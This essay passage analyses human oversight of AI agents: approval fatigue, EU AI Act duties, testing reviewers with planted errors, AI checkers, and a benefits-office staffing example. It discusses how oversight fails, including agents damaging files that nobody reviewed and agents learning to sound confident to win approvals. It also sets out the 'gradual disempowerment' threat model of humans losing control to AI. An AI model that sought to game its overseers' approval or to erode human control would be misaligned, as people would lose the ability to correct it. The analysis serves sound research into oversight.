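Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention to them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Others stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, no one reviewed the agent's actions before they went through, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

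Fatigue is not the whole explanation, because in Yan's experiment, which took about 11 minutes, people who decided on ten actions blocked no more of the unrequested ones than people who decided on 18. Experience also seems to change how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes and 3% of individual requests. People may therefore do better with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

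Someone who approves without really checking can still be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn against bringing human experts into a chain of AI agents "merely to absorb liability" when they have no meaningful control over the result.

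The benefits office could easily create such a zone. If the system makes 400 recommendations a day and four caseworkers approve them over a seven-hour shift, each caseworker has about four minutes per claim. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, each caseworker can check only 14 of the 100 claims they sign. When the cleaner loses the housing payment, the record shows that a trained person with full authority approved the decision. The office may have met the wording of Article 14, but the caseworker can be blamed for a decision they may not have had time to check.

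Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine, low-risk actions through and asking for a written justification when the system is uncertain or the stakes are high. The overseer could then focus on the claims that need attention. But this relies on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and they point out elsewhere that current models are often overconfident when wrong. The system in the example showed no uncertainty about the cleaner's income.

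The Act deals with this only weakly. It requires the system's maker to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but a caseworker who is well aware of it may still have only four minutes to review each claim. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that build AI when the system's design and the conditions of its use also cause the bias. The awareness requirement would also be hard to enforce. A regulator would have a stronger case against an understaffed office under Article 26, since enough time is surely part of the "necessary support" it requires.

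### Testing and training the overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's point about automated plants to AI agents. They also describe a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, an agent trained on their approvals will learn to sound confident.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, of which planting errors is probably the most useful to a regulator. An office could insert claims with known mistakes and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they caught 30 out of 50, their true catch rate would probably lie between 46% and 74%. This result would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see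 the system's. But they acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without getting better at the job.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users only had to judge search results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while it is still working. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that tired people don't read them and that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can make matters worse. The third and most serious is that AI will become reliable enough to need no human overseer. They reply that nobody has shown this yet and that the law requires oversight now. That is a fair answer for 2026, but it doesn't show that people will always be the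 best check on AI's work.

### Letting machines do the checking

If the figures from Anthropic's test are right, the AI system caught 89% of dangerous commands, more than six times as many as people did. If a person then reviewed everything the system had passed, and caught 13.6% of the remaining dangerous commands, the total would rise to only 90.5%, and that person would have to read thousands of harmless commands.

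Automatic tests and formal proofs can be more reliable than any reviewer. A test runs a program on an example and compares the result with the right answer. A formal proof shows that a statement about the program holds in every case, and a small checking program can verify each step of the proof. Someone who trusts the checker doesn't have to understand a proof thousands of pages long, but still has to read the statement and decide whether it is what they wanted. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing work among agents in pieces small enough for such checks.

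In the benefits office, software could prove that the formula never pays a family less because it has another child, but somebody has to contact the employer or the cleaner to confirm that the cleaner had left the first job. Another AI agent could do this, and might well do it sooner than a caseworker with 99 other claims.

Insisting on human judgment can also add errors, as it did in the example of the bank's refused loans. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share h of its errors but overturns a share f of its right decisions, review reduces the total number of errors only if

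f < he/(1 − e).

If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer corrects 80% of its errors, the reviewer can overturn up to 8.9% of the right decisions before doing more harm than good. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit falls to 1.6%, so fewer reviewers will be good enough to help as AI improves.

An AI checker built on the same model as the system it checks may make the same mistakes, and an attacker who can fool one may be able to fool both. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few models could cause many systems to fail at once. An office can reduce this risk by buying its checker, or a reserve system, from a different company. A reserve system could also process claims while the main one is off. Without a reserve, the need to keep processing claims is the strongest practical reason to keep skilled staff.

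Combining people and AI can have mixed results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld its predictions in some medical cases and left those cases to the person. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, in which people missed something that was there.

### Gradual disempowerment

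Some researchers see a danger in institutions that no longer need people, even if machines check each other perfectly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power.

They start by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, companies and governments have a reason to replace people, because those that refuse will fall behind their rivals. People then have less bargaining power. A strike doesn't threaten a company without workers, and a government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to fear its citizens.

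Losses in one area also worsen losses in others. Automated companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control. They cite Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's earlier account of a gradual handover to AI as institutions compete to work faster.

The benefits office is a small example of how this might happen. A government that wanted to unlawfully cut off benefits to thousands of people would once have needed hundreds of caseworkers to cooperate, and some would have refused or told a journalist. With an AI system and four overseers, it needs to persuade or replace only those four.

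*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because AI depends on factories, power stations and political permission, which a society in serious trouble might stop providing. But the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe need not disrupt any of these, since the economy could grow quickly throughout.

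Another objection is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are powerful in many democracies because they vote. Defenders of the argument can reply that these countries still depend on working people, many of them the pensioners' own children, so the example doesn't show what happens when a state needs nobody's work. Even so, pensioners' influence shows that laws and customs can protect people long after they stop being useful, which gives societies more time to respond than the theory might suggest.

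Critics also argue that people will notice the change and vote to stop it, perhaps with help from AI agents that represent their interests. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that gain from automation will use their growing power against such efforts. This is possible, but companies have often lost political fights with voters. The theory identifies a real source of human influence that may weaken, but it gives no good way to estimate how likely the worst outcome is.

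If the theory is right, a few well-trained overseers are not enough, because they could correct mistakes but institutions would still not depend on the rest of the population. Giving thousands of people unnecessary work would not help much, because a government could dismiss them without losing anything. Voting rights, ownership of AI companies and courts that can overrule the government would probably do more to preserve people's influence than keeping caseworkers practised at their work.

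### Which tasks need skilled people, and how many

A task needs people who can do it unaided if machines can't check the result well, mistakes are serious, and the work can't wait. Most tasks meet only some of these conditions.

| Task | Can machines check the result? | What if it stops for a week? | Who needs the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a restaurant | Mostly | Almost nothing | Nobody in particular |
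| Changing well-tested software | Largely | Usually a delay | A few people who can judge whether the tests are right |
| Calculating a benefit from agreed facts | Yes | Some people can't pay their rent | A few people who know the rules and can do urgent claims |
| Settling disputed facts in a claim | Only partly | Some people can't pay their rent | Enough caseworkers to handle urgent claims |

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, borders and asylum. If each person misses 40% of false matches and they work independently, both will miss 16%. If the second person can see that the first has approved the match, the benefit may be much smaller.

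For most other systems, overseers can check a random sample instead of every case. If a share p of decisions is wrong and a reviewer catches a share s of the errors they see, the office needs to review about

n = 3/(ps)

decisions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. With errors in 2% of decisions, a skilled reviewer who catches 80% of them needs to check about 190. At half an hour each, that is two and a half weeks' work. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, like the people in Anthropic's test, would need about 1,100 decisions and nearly 15 weeks. A few skilled reviewers are therefore worth more than a large number of poor ones.

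Keeping the office open without AI takes more people. If a caseworker can decide eight claims a day by hand, the office needs 50 caseworkers to handle 400 claims a day. But if only one claim in ten is urgent, five caseworkers can decide those while the rest wait, and a team of eight would allow for holidays and illness. After two weeks, 3,600 claims would be waiting. Whether eight people are enough depends on how long the system is likely to be off and how long the other claimants can wait.

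Those eight caseworkers also need practice. If each of them decided claims by hand one day a week, the office would have to keep 64 of its 2,000 weekly claims away from the system, or about 3%. If it chose those claims at random, it could also find out whether the caseworkers or the system made more mistakes.
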